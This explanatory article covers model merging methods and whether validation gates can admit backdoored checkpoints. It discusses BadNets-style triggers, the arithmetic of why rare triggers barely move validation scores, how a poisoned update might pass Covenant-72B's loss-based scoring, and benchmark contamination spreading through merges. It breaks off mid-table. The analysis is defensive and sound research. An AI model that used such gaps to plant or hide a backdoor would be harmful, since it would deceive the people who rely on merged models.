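# Backdoored checkpoints and validation-gated model merging

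## Merging models, and what a backdoor is

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output. It requires no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than any single model that went into it. People merging models often have more candidates than they want, so many procedures use a validation gate, a rule that scores the candidates on held-out data (examples kept back from training) and admits only those that do well.

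A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. The security worry is that a model with a backdoor could pass the gate, and the merged model may then have the backdoor too. How likely this is depends on how merging works and on what distinguishes a backdoor from other faults.

### Weights, checkpoints and the shared base

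Developers usually set a large language model's billions of weights in two stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines pre-training as the stage in which a model learns general patterns from vast amounts of unlabelled data. It defines fine-tuning as further training on task-specific data to adapt the model to a particular task or domain. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, and the base model of a group of checkpoints is the pre-trained model they all descend from.

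Fine-tuning changes a model's weights very little. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that the changes were usually within 0.002 per weight in the language models they examined, whereas continued pre-training quickly produced changes of around 0.03.

Merging combines the weights of two models position by position, the first weight of one with the first weight of the other, and so on. This makes sense only if the models share an architecture, meaning they have the same layers, of the same sizes, in the same order.

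A shared architecture is usually not enough, because two networks can compute the same function with their units in different orders. If one unit in a layer responds to edges and another to colour, swapping them and rewiring the next layer to match leaves the network's output unchanged. The number of equivalent arrangements is enormous. For layers of *n* units, Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, put it at *n* factorial raised to the power of the number of hidden layers. Two networks that started from different random weights will have settled into different arrangements, so averaging them blends edge detection with colour detection in both positions. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which accuracy dropped catastrophically when researchers interpolated between networks with entirely separate training histories.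 Fine-tuning from a common base avoids this problem because each unit largely keeps the role it had after pre-training. Some methods realign the units of unrelated networks before merging, but most people who merge language models stick to one base.

Distance matters as well. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, a measure of the model's error. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds a constant *C*, then for two checkpoints with weights θ₁ and θ₂, Song and Zheng give the bound

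loss of the averaged model − average of the two losses ≤ (*C*/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Checkpoints that have stayed close to the same base are close to each other, so the right-hand side is small and averaging them cannot do much harm. The guarantee reaches only as far as the data on which someone measures the loss.

### The merge formula

The standard notation comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Subtract the base model's weights from a fine-tuned checkpoint's weights, and the list of differences is that checkpoint's task vector. To merge, scale the task vectors and add them to the base:

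merged weights = base weights + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Each τ is one checkpoint's task vector. Each λ is a merging coefficient, which sets how much of that checkpoint's change the merge includes. A coefficient of 0 leaves the checkpoint out. With only one task vector and a coefficient of 1, the formula gives back the fine-tuned checkpoint.

To see the arithmetic of merging, suppose two people each fine-tune the same toy base model, which has three weights, and produce checkpoints A and B.

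| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Checkpoint A | 1.4 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Checkpoint B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Task vector A | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Task vector B | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Merged, both coefficients 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 2.0 |

The first weight moves by 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.1, from 1.0 to 1.1. Only B changed the second weight, so the merged model keeps half of B's change. The two changes to the third weight cancel, so it stays at the base value.

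Real task vectors cancel less than these do. In the image models that Ilharco and colleagues studied, task vectors for different tasks were close to orthogonal, meaning they pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The largest exceptions were among similar tasks, such as reading different kinds of digits. This near-orthogonality helps explain why several task vectors can be added to one model without much interference.

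A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, and the formula does not separate intended changes from unintended ones. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an older language model, on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the base model, in effect using a negative coefficient, and the share fell to 0.8% with little loss of fluency. Adding a random vector of comparable size left the share at 4.8%. A task vector can therefore transfer an undesirable behaviour much as it transfers a skill.

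### Averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

Simple averaging gives each of *n* checkpoints the coefficient 1/*n*. The merge in the table is a simple average, since 1.1 is the mean of 1.4 and 0.8. Task arithmetic uses the same sum, but its coefficient doesn't depend on the number of checkpoints. Whoever does the merging typically picks the value by trying several on held-out data. Another option is a fixed 0.3, which *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes as working well for models from different domains. The difference between averaging and task arithmetic grows with the size of the merge. Averaging ten checkpoints multiplies every task vector by 0.1, while task arithmetic at 0.3 keeps three times as much of each. The choice of method therefore affects dilution, the weakening of one checkpoint's contribution when others are added.

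Two refinements, TIES and DARE, appear often in the literature. TIES resets all but the largest changes in each task vector to zero, picks the sign with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. (For the first weight in the table, if both changes were large enough to keep, TIES would use A's +0.4 and discard B's −0.2.) DARE randomly deletes a share *p* of each task vector's entries and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − *p*), so that the expected effect on a layer's output stays the same. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% and sometimes 99% of the changes with little effect on performance.

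Researchers disagree on whether the refinements beat the plain methods. Yadav and colleagues reported that TIES outperformed the strongest alternative by an average of 2.3 percentage points on language tasks and 1.7 on vision tasks when merging models with clearly separate specialities. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged public checkpoints whose purposes overlapped and sometimes conflicted. They gathered twelve fine-tuned checkpoints for each of four language models and tested six merging methods on sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than both the base and every checkpoint merged into it, and the gain was generally under 1%. TIES stayed near the base model's score, though this may be partly because Hitit and colleagues ran it with an overall scaling factor of 0.1, which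 by itself keeps a merged model close to its base.

*Souper-Model* (2025) reports tests in which simply averaging carefully selected candidate models gave steadier results than TIES and DARE, which caused severe losses in areas such as tool use. If this holds generally, the choice of models matters at least as much as the method used to merge them, and people who merge models have good reason to be selective.

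### Why people merge, and whose checkpoints they use

Merging is attractive mainly because it takes less work and computing power than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires data, code and a lot of experimenting with settings, while merging can require only choosing a few coefficients. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, notes that people do it on consumer hardware, sometimes without a graphics processor. Merging also takes less computation than an ensemble, in which several models each answer and a program combines their answers, because only the merged model has to run.

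Ilharco and colleagues merged every pair from a set of eight image classifiers, and the merged models kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the specialists they replaced. The best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. Merging can also combine skills. For example, merging a model that writes code with one that speaks Japanese can produce a model that writes code from Japanese instructions. Crisostomi estimates that merging produced roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the hosting site Hugging Face.

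Merging happens in two rather different situations. In one, a team merges its own checkpoints. Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and throw the rest away. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the versions instead. They merged versions of one large image model using a "greedy" procedure, which kept a version only if adding it did not lower held-out accuracy. The merged model scored 90.94% on the ImageNet benchmark, against 90.78% for the best single version. Crisostomi describes this as the usual practice in industry. The team knows what data went into every checkpoint and who ran the training. It still has to trust whoever made the base model, but that was already true before the merge.

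In the other situation, the checkpoints come from strangers. This is the most common situation in the open-source community, where people merge public fine-tuned models, often without access to their training data. Ilharco and colleagues did this on a small scale when they searched the Hugging Face Hub for task vectors that might improve a text classifier, found 427 compatible checkpoints, and tried each one. Zhang and colleagues say that collecting models from open platforms or third parties is common practice, and point out that these may not be trustworthy. They also describe a corporate version, in which companies contribute models trained on private data that the others never see.

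The arithmetic is the same whether a team merges its own checkpoints or outside ones. Outside checkpoints require more trust, because each one adds another person who could have tampered with the weights. A team that fully controls its own training runs doesn't have this risk when it merges the resulting checkpoints.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

The input feature that sets off a backdoor is its trigger. The idea of a backdoor entered neural network research largely through *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), whose simplest example was a network that reads handwritten digits. The backdoor's trigger was a small visual mark that never appeared in the ordinary images. The network was meant to read digits normally unless the mark was present, in which case it was meant to give the next digit up, so that a 3 came out as a 4.

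Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. On ordinary digits, it was 99.50% for an honestly trained network and 99.52% for the backdoored one. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants, which was 99.44% here. The two measures use separate sets of inputs, and neither can be calculated from the other.

An attack success rate should be compared with the trigger's effect on a clean model, because a trigger can cause errors even without a backdoor. In another experiment by Gu and colleagues, the trigger was an object stuck on a road sign, and the attack succeeded if the network gave any wrong answer. Adding the object reduced a clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the backdoored network's from 86.4% to 1.3%. Some of the backdoored network's errors would presumably have happened without the backdoor,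 but clearly not most of them. The backdoored network was also somewhat less accurate on images without the trigger, so backdoored networks don't always match clean ones as closely as in the digit experiment.

The same terms apply to language models, where the trigger is some feature of the text and the goal is an unwanted response. Success is harder to measure here, because someone has to decide whether a free-form answer counts. Vassilev and colleagues add that, for the attack to work in any kind of model, the trigger must be rare in normal use. A common trigger would activate the backdoor often, and users would notice.

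### What a backdoor is not

Every model makes ordinary errors. The honest digit reader got 1.19% of nines and 0.10% of zeros wrong without anyone arranging it. Ordinary errors occur on ordinary inputs and lower clean accuracy, while a backdoor's errors occur when the trigger is present and follow a pattern that somebody chose. The distinction is harder to draw inside the network. Vassilev and colleagues describe research showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. A model could pick up a strange association from its training data by accident and behave just as if someone had planted it. The two cases would differ only in the model's history, which the weights do not record.

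An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. The model itself may not have been tampered with. The attacker exploits a weakness that training happened to leave, whereas the maker of a backdoor creates the weakness and can pick the trigger freely. Someone merging models can keep a backdoor out by refusing a suspect checkpoint, but this doesn't protect against adversarial examples, which also work on models nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if researchers solved the problem of adversarial examples, because recognising some property of an input and treating it specially is what neural networks are for.

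Malware in a model file is a separate problem. Some checkpoint formats can hold program code alongside the weights, and opening such a file can run the code. This attack targets the computer and can succeed before any models are merged. Scanners that search files for suspicious code have found malware on public hubs. A backdoored checkpoint need not contain any such code, because the planted behaviour exists only in what the network computes from its weights. Using a file format that stores only weights therefore protects against this malware but not against backdoors.

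## How validation scores decide what enters a merge

A validation score is a single number that measures a model's performance on held-out data, such as the share of questions it answers correctly. People who merge models use it to decide whether to admit a checkpoint, what merging coefficient to give it, and whether to accept the merged model. Many procedures use the score for only one of these decisions and make the others by a fixed rule.

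The simplest way to decide which checkpoints enter a merge is to judge each one on its own. Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, trained image classifiers under many different settings, ranked them by accuracy on a held-out set and merged the best ones. They describe their merging method as data-free because its formula uses only weights, but their experiments still depended on the held-out data to select the models.

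Setting a coefficient is a finer-grained way to decide what enters a merge, because it lets you include a checkpoint at reduced strength instead of excluding it. Anyone who tunes coefficients by held-out score is therefore running a validation gate, even if they never reject a checkpoint outright.

Deciding whether to accept the finished merge means comparing it, usually with the best single model or a rival merge. A merge can fail this comparison even if every checkpoint in it scored well individually, because good checkpoints sometimes combine badly.

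### Greedy soups

The greedy procedure of Wortsman and colleagues scores every checkpoint on the held-out set and sorts them from best to worst. The best checkpoint is admitted automatically. The procedure then averages the next checkpoint's weights with those of the checkpoints already admitted and scores the result. If the score is at least as high as before, the new checkpoint stays in the merge. Otherwise it is permanently excluded. The procedure repeats this test for each remaining checkpoint.

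Suppose someone has four checkpoints with these (invented) scores:

| Candidate | Its own score | Trial merge | Score of trial merge | Score to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | A alone | 80.0 | none | Admit |
| B | 79.5 | A, B | 80.6 | 80.0 | Admit |
| C | 79.1 | A, B, C | 80.4 | 80.6 | Reject |
| D | 77.8 | A, B, D | 80.6 | 80.6 | Admit |

The finished soup is the average of A, B and D, each with a coefficient of one third, and it scores 80.6.

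C scores higher than D on its own, but adding C lowered the merge's score, while adding D left it unchanged. Taking the three highest-scoring checkpoints would have merged A, B and C instead. Because the rule accepts ties, a checkpoint can enter the merge without improving it, as D did, provided it doesn't lower the score on the held-out set.

The procedure is called greedy because it never reverses a choice. Four checkpoints can form fifteen soups, counting single models, and the procedure scored only seven. For example, it never tried A and D without B, which might have been better.

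The procedure guarantees that the soup is no worse than the best single model on the validation set, because the soup starts out as that model and no later step can lower its score. In the example, the score to match goes from 80.0 to 80.6 and never comes down. The guarantee doesn't depend on what is in the checkpoints, so it would hold even if one of them were malicious.

The guarantee is also limited to the average score on the validation set. On other data, even data of the same kind, sampling error could reverse a small lead. The soup can do worse than the best model on individual inputs. If it corrects 100 of the best model's mistakes and makes 40 new ones, its score shows only the net gain of 60 correct answers.

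Wortsman and colleagues held out about 2% of the ImageNet training images, then fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times with different settings. The greedy procedure kept only 5 of the 72 checkpoints. The merged model scored 81.03% on the test images, against 80.38% for the best single model. Averaging all 72 gave 79.97%, which is worse than using the best single model alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from leaving checkpoints out, particularly those that a high learning rate had moved far from the base model.

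The much larger image model's soup combined 14 of 58 versions and scored 90.94%, while the single version that the same held-out set would have picked scored 90.72%. Wortsman and colleagues also tried both on other test sets. On two of the eight sets in total, some individual model did significantly better than the soup, which shows that the best performer on the held-out set isn't necessarily the best everywhere. This is no argument for using a single model instead, because the researchers could identify those better models only by looking at the test results.

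There is another hint of this in the CLIP experiment. Wortsman and colleagues tested the models on five sets of images that differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs, such as sketches. The average of all 72 models scored 51.45% on these, slightly above the greedy soup's 50.75%, so some of the models that the gate rejected for lowering ordinary accuracy apparently helped with unusual images. The effect is small, and the greedy soup still beat the best single model by almost three points. So for honestly trained checkpoints, a good score on ordinary inputs usually goes with good performance on somewhat different ones.

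Wortsman and colleagues also let an optimiser choose the coefficients, instead of deciding yes or no for each checkpoint. The result was 80.89% with one coefficient per model and improved slightly to 81.37% with separate coefficients for each layer. However, the optimiser had to hold all the models in memory at once, which is impractical for large networks.

### Searching for a recipe

A greedy soup tries each checkpoint once, whereas evolutionary search builds and scores many merges, using the results so far to choose what to try next. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI in Tokyo used evolutionary search to make a model that solves mathematics problems in Japanese. They started from three public checkpoints fine-tuned from the base model Mistral 7B. One was good at Japanese and two at mathematics in English.

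Their merging recipe combined TIES and DARE and had six adjustable numbers. For each checkpoint, one number set its weight in the merge and another set the share of its changes to keep. The search worked like this:

1. Generate a small batch of recipes at random around a starting point.
2. Build the merged model for each recipe and score it.
3. Move the centre of the random sampling towards the recipes that scored well.
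4. Repeat, and at the end keep the best recipe found.

Akiba and colleagues ran 1,000 trials. Each merged model answered 1,069 mathematics questions in Japanese, and an answer counted as correct if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

This amounts to running a validation gate a thousand times. Each trial produces a finished merge, which influences later recipes only if it scores well enough. The selection pressure is strong, but it only favours getting those 1,069 questions right. A behaviour that never affects those answers doesn't change a recipe's chance of being selected.

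The best of a thousand attempts will look better than it is on the questions used to pick it, so Akiba and colleagues tested the selected one on 250 separate questions. It got 52.0% right, while the best of the three original checkpoints got 30.0%. Merging the same three checkpoints by the same method with settings from a standard guide scored 35.2%, so the search accounted for most of the improvement.

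The search gave the three checkpoints similar weights that added up to nearly 2, so each had a weight of roughly two thirds. Simple averaging would have given each one third. Akiba and colleagues take this as a sign that amplifying the checkpoints' contributions worked better than interpolating between them. This matters to anyone who hopes that merging will dilute a bad checkpoint, because the search reduced dilution without being designed to, simply because doing so raised the score.

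Akiba and colleagues also had trouble choosing validation questions. They first tried questions from the training portion of GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, but the scores were uninformative because the makers of public mathematics models had already trained them on those questions. They switched to translated questions from the test portion. Someone merging strangers' checkpoints can't always make this kind of correction, because the makers often don't publish their training data. The makers of both mathematics checkpoints in this experiment hadn't published theirs.

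Akiba and colleagues also tested adding checkpoints that were irrelevant to the task to the pool. With eight added, the final merge scored 40.8%, down from 50.0% with none. Some of them may have entered the merge and done harm, or the search may have had too many parameters to adjust. Either way, a score-driven search does not reliably filter out unhelpful checkpoints, even when their harm shows in the score.

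### Choosing among merges from one training run

Developers of large language models now use validation scores more modestly, to choose among averages of their own checkpoints. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training a 120-billion-weight model on 25 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). NVIDIA saved a checkpoint about every 25 billion tokens, but benchmark results fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. Averaging several recent checkpoints gave a steadier measure of the model's quality.

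NVIDIA averaged the checkpoints from the last 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens (about 5, 10 and 20 checkpoints) and picked the average that did best on 12 benchmarks. For most of the run, the best average beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points. Without merging, each reliable reading would have required extra training to finish a copy of the model, which NVIDIA estimates could have added up to about 16% of the computation for the whole run. The advantage of merging mostly disappeared in the last fifth of training, but NVIDIA still chose a merge as the final base model, using checkpoints from a 500-billion-token window.

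NVIDIA used benchmark scores only to choose among finished merges. The window length determined which checkpoints went into each merge, and a fixed formula determined their coefficients.

The merge with the best validation rank isn't always adopted. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) compared 22 merges with a checkpoint of their model, Soofi S, that they had already selected from the same training run. They ranked the candidates on two English and two German measures. The best merge had an average rank of 3.00 and the selected checkpoint 9.25, but the team kept the unmerged checkpoint. The differences in accuracy were tiny. The merge scored 80.34% in German, compared with 80.10% for the checkpoint, and 77.28% in English, compared with 77.39%. With so many candidates so close together, a small difference in score can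 mean a large difference in rank.

Both developers merged only checkpoints that they had trained themselves, so their gates had to guard only against weak checkpoints and bad combinations.

Even so, Droste and colleagues missed a serious fault while watching their scores. They meant to train on practice questions from various benchmarks but accidentally included paraphrased questions from GPQA, a science benchmark they were using for evaluation. GPQA has no training portion, but its entire test set is labeled "train", so the software that assembled the data treated it as training data. The model's score on the hardest GPQA questions then rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the later stages of training. Nobody suspected a problem because the rise was gradual and similar in size to the gains on other benchmarks. Outsiders found the mistake after the release by looking through the published data.

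This was an accident that inflated a score, while a backdoor is deliberate and may leave scores unchanged, so the case isn't evidence of how often backdoors get past a gate. But even a team with full access to its own data and training run did not detect the fault from the scores. Someone found it by inspecting the data.

### Scoring updates from strangers

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion weights that strangers trained together over the internet (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Anyone with enough computing power could join without approval. At least 70 participants contributed, and a blockchain-based system paid them in digital tokens according to how useful their work was.

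Training went in rounds. In each round, every participant trained a copy of the same shared model on assigned text for 30 steps and submitted the change in weights. The system averaged the changes it admitted and added the average to the shared model. Each change is in effect a small task vector with the shared model as its base, so every round was a merge. If the system admitted the maximum of 20 participants, each change had a coefficient of about 0.05.

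A gate called Gauntlet decided whose changes to admit. The system's validators, who do the scoring, apply a participant's change to the shared model and measure whether the loss goes down. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, define the score in a way that comes to

score = *L*(θ, *D*) − *L*(θ + βτ, *D*)

where *L* is the loss, θ is the shared model's weights, τ is the participant's change, *D* is a random sample of training text and β is a small scaling factor. If the loss is 2.300 before the change and 2.298 after it, the score is +0.002. A change that makes the model worse on the sample gets a negative score.

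Individual scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validators can't test everyone every time. They therefore rank the participants they do test and keep a running rating for each, much as competitive games rate their players. On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round of the Covenant-72B run, and the system admitted 16.9. Some of the others were probably left out only because they were surplus, since the designers wanted spare participants ready to replace anyone who dropped out.

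The system pays for useful work, and much of Gauntlet is designed to stop participants from getting paid without doing any. A participant might submit a copy of someone else's change, or register several times and submit the same change under each name. To catch both, the validators give every participant different text to train on. They then check whether the participant's change improves the model more on that text than on random text, as it should if the participant trained on it.

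Other checks handle participants who are late, send nothing, use the wrong format or are out of sync with the shared model. The system also rescales the changes before averaging them, because one very large change could otherwise outweigh the rest.

In the 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues mention poisoning, in which a participant deliberately submits a harmful change. They expect that harmful changes will often get bad loss scores and so lose their influence, but they acknowledge that the system remains vulnerable to malicious participants whom the scoring doesn't detect. They don't discuss backdoors, and neither does the main text of *Covenant-72B*.

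The loss score measures only how the model does on the sampled text, so a harmful change that made no difference on ordinary text would not get a bad score. This is an inference from how the score works, and neither paper tests it or gives any sign that a participant tried it. An attacker would also face obstacles, since each participant has a small share in any round and the others keep training the model afterwards. The papers don't measure how much protection that gives.

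### The argument for worrying

All these gates raise the same concern, which comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. A gate's score depends only on behaviour on the validation inputs.
2. A checkpoint can behave well on those inputs and badly on others.
3. The bad behaviour survives merging.
4. No other check stops the checkpoint.

Therefore, the gate can admit a harmful checkpoint, and the merged model can inherit the harm.

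A validation gate, by definition, scores a model only on the validation inputs, and any choice of inputs leaves some out. A model can behave well on some inputs and badly on others. For example, the backdoored digit reader in the *BadNets* experiment was as accurate on ordinary digits as a network without the backdoor, but it was almost always wrong when the trigger was present.

Those two premises show that a gate which scores checkpoints individually can let a harmful one through, but they don't show that this does any damage. If merging reliably destroyed backdoors, admitting a backdoored checkpoint would waste effort but wouldn't be dangerous. Whether a backdoor survives could easily depend on the coefficient, which was about 0.05 in a full round of Covenant-72B training and roughly two thirds in the Japanese mathematics model. It could also matter whether the gate comes before or after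 the merge.

Other checks might stop the checkpoint, such as inspecting the weights, testing for hidden behaviour or refusing checkpoints of unknown origin. Whether they do depends on what is technically possible and on whether people actually use them.

The premises must also be true of the same checkpoint, so evidence for each from a different model would not establish the conclusion. A backdoor strong enough to survive merging might lower clean accuracy so much that the checkpoint fails the gate, while one that leaves clean accuracy intact might disappear in the merge. The conclusion is only that a gate can admit a harmful checkpoint. How often this happens depends on how many such checkpoints people publish, which validation scores cannot measure.

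## What a passing score does and does not show

A validation score estimates a model's average accuracy over the whole distribution from which the validation inputs came, such as school mathematics questions. Rare inputs count for very little in such an average. If a trigger appears in a share *q* of ordinary inputs, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *q*) × clean accuracy + *q* × accuracy on triggered inputs

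If the trigger appears in one in a million ordinary inputs (*q* = 10⁻⁶), a backdoor that makes every triggered answer wrong lowers the overall accuracy the gate measures by at most 0.0001 percentage points, however dangerous those answers are. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every request, so its rarity in ordinary use does not limit the harm they can do.

### Zero failures in 2,000 tests

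Suppose a tester looks for one particular kind of failure and finds none in *n* tests. The failure could still be fairly common. If it occurs on a share *p* of inputs, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

For 2,000 tests, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. A model that passes all 2,000 could therefore still fail on about one input in 670, or about 1,500 times a day in a service that handles a million daily requests.

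Even this bound holds only if the test inputs are independent draws from the distribution the model will face in use, and if the tester recognises every failure. It also assumes that the tester chose the model before testing it. If someone instead tests 20 candidates that each fail 0.15% of the time, each has a 5% chance of passing every test. If their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one candidate does so. A bound that covers all 20 at once is about twice as high, at 6/*n* or 0.30%.

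The same arithmetic gives the chance that a test includes a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary input per million, the chance that 2,000 inputs include it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 3 million inputs.

A validation gate can miss a backdoor even when a validation question contains the trigger. A model with 76.5% accuracy already gets 470 of 2,000 questions wrong. If the trigger causes one more wrong answer, the score drops by 0.05 percentage points, and a gate that only counts correct answers would treat that answer like any other mistake.

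### Noise, and the best of many candidates

For a model with accuracy *a* tested on *n* inputs, the standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). At 76.5% accuracy on 2,000 inputs, it is about 0.95 points, so two equally good checkpoints can easily differ by a point by chance. Shrinking the standard error to 0.0001 points, the effect of the one-in-a-million backdoor, would take about 180 billion inputs.

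Choosing the best of many candidates turns this noise into a bias, known as the winner's curse, because the highest score is probably inflated by chance. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. So if 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 76.5%, the best score will be about 1.8 points too high on average, or 78.3%.

For merging, 1.8 points is probably an overestimate. Checkpoints from the same base tend to get the same questions wrong, so a lucky set of questions raises all their scores together and has less effect on the differences between them. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the expected excess halves to 0.9 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives this kind of similarity as one reason popular benchmarks have stayed useful despite years of reuse.

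The upward bias in a winner's score is still large enough to matter in practice. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it by repeatedly ranking the models on smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks and measuring how much each winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first with 79.2%, which they estimate was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated bias in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

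A passing score shows even less when the validation set is small. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) describes greedily selecting models for an ensemble using 200 validation examples. Each example was worth half a percentage point, so a difference of one example could determine which models were selected, and several combinations tied exactly.

A failing score can mislead too. Lee and Ngo trained 30 image classifiers, each on only nine of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Averaging all 30 gave 98.81% accuracy. A greedy gate that started from the best model reached only 89.16%, because it permanently rejected checkpoints that didn't help immediately but would have helped in combination with others.

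### Reusing the same questions

In many merging procedures, each score influences which candidate gets built next. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), if *k* models are fixed before being tested on *n* examples, the gap between measured and true performance is at most on the order of √((log *k*)/*n*), but it can be as large as √(*k*/*n*) if each model can depend on earlier scores.

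For the Japanese mathematics merge, with 1,000 trials on 1,069 questions, the first formula gives about 8 points and the second about 97, which is too large to guarantee anything. Both figures leave out constant factors. The second formula describes a worst case, and that search did not come close to it, since the winning recipe also did well on separate questions. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) similarly cites replication studies in which the best models on a heavily reused test set also did well on a newly collected one.

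Selecting on a very small validation set can make the score much too high. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The greedy soup uses a similar rule for weights. After up to 20 rounds, the final score on the fixed set exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the fixed set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

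Most proposals after the first round made the instructions worse, but some passed by chance. Stricter acceptance rules did not improve results over whole runs. Testing the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, but any single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

Evolutionary merging encourages the use of small validation sets, because every trial merge has to be tested on them. *MERGE³* (2025), a method for evolutionary merging on consumer hardware, saves time by estimating each merge's accuracy from a reduced dataset. The simplest safeguard against overfitting to the validation set is to keep a separate test set and use it once, at the end. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes instead a "reusable holdout" that limits how much each result reveals about the data, so an analyst can use the same set many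 times without overfitting to it.

### When the test questions leak

A score can also be too high because the model saw the questions during training. Researchers call this contamination, and it is common with public benchmarks. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text for training language models, contains 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science test.

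Contamination matters less for a gate if it affects every candidate equally, because a gate compares scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, and again on paraphrased versions of the questions. The rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. But a model deliberately trained on the test questions of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, fell 17 places when the wording changed.

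Merging can create this kind of unequal contamination because a contaminated checkpoint gives its descendants an advantage over other models. In the forum post *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, for example, rishiraj traced the spread of Marcoroni-7B-v3, which users of the Open LLM Leaderboard suspected had been trained on GSM8K questions. The leaderboard's maintainers had removed similar models but missed this one, and people used it in many merges.

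Another user traced a popular merge back to Marcoroni through three intermediate models. The merge's maker, mlabonne, accepted the criticism and wrote, "I'm embarrassed I inadvertently spread contaminated models." Nobody in the discussion proved that Marcoroni was contaminated, and one participant warned against hasty accusations.

The evidence was clearer for a checkpoint called Turdus, whose author had acknowledged the contamination. *Garrulus and Turdus based models*, a forum post by MichaelKarpe, lists merges that used Turdus or a related checkpoint. Every model of the same size that then ranked above one of mlabonne's merges appeared to be contaminated, and a maintainer flagged the models on the list. Contamination also came from shared training data. *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, another forum post, points to two popular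 fine-tuning datasets that contained prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's benchmarks.

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) presents a test for inflated benchmark scores that needs no access to training data. The test predicts a model's score from its performance on a reference set, which can be paraphrased questions, newly generated ones or a different benchmark for the same task. It uses other models to allow for differences in difficulty, and treats any large excess over the prediction as contamination. The top three models with 7 billion weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard in May 2024 scored about 7 points higher on GSM8K than their results on newly generated questions predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that this could come from selection among thousands of models, made worse by people tuning merges on benchmark scores. The test deliberately counts overfitting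 by selection as contamination because it also inflates the score.

As in the feared backdoor scenario, people in these cases chose checkpoints by score, and a hidden property of a checkpoint reached many later merges without their makers knowing. But leaked questions raise a checkpoint's score, so the gates made contaminated checkpoints more likely to be selected. Selection by score doesn't favour backdoors in this way, though a backdoored checkpoint can still pass if the backdoor doesn't lower its score.

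### A planted behaviour leaves the score correct

| Problem | Validation score | Score on fresh questions of the same kind |
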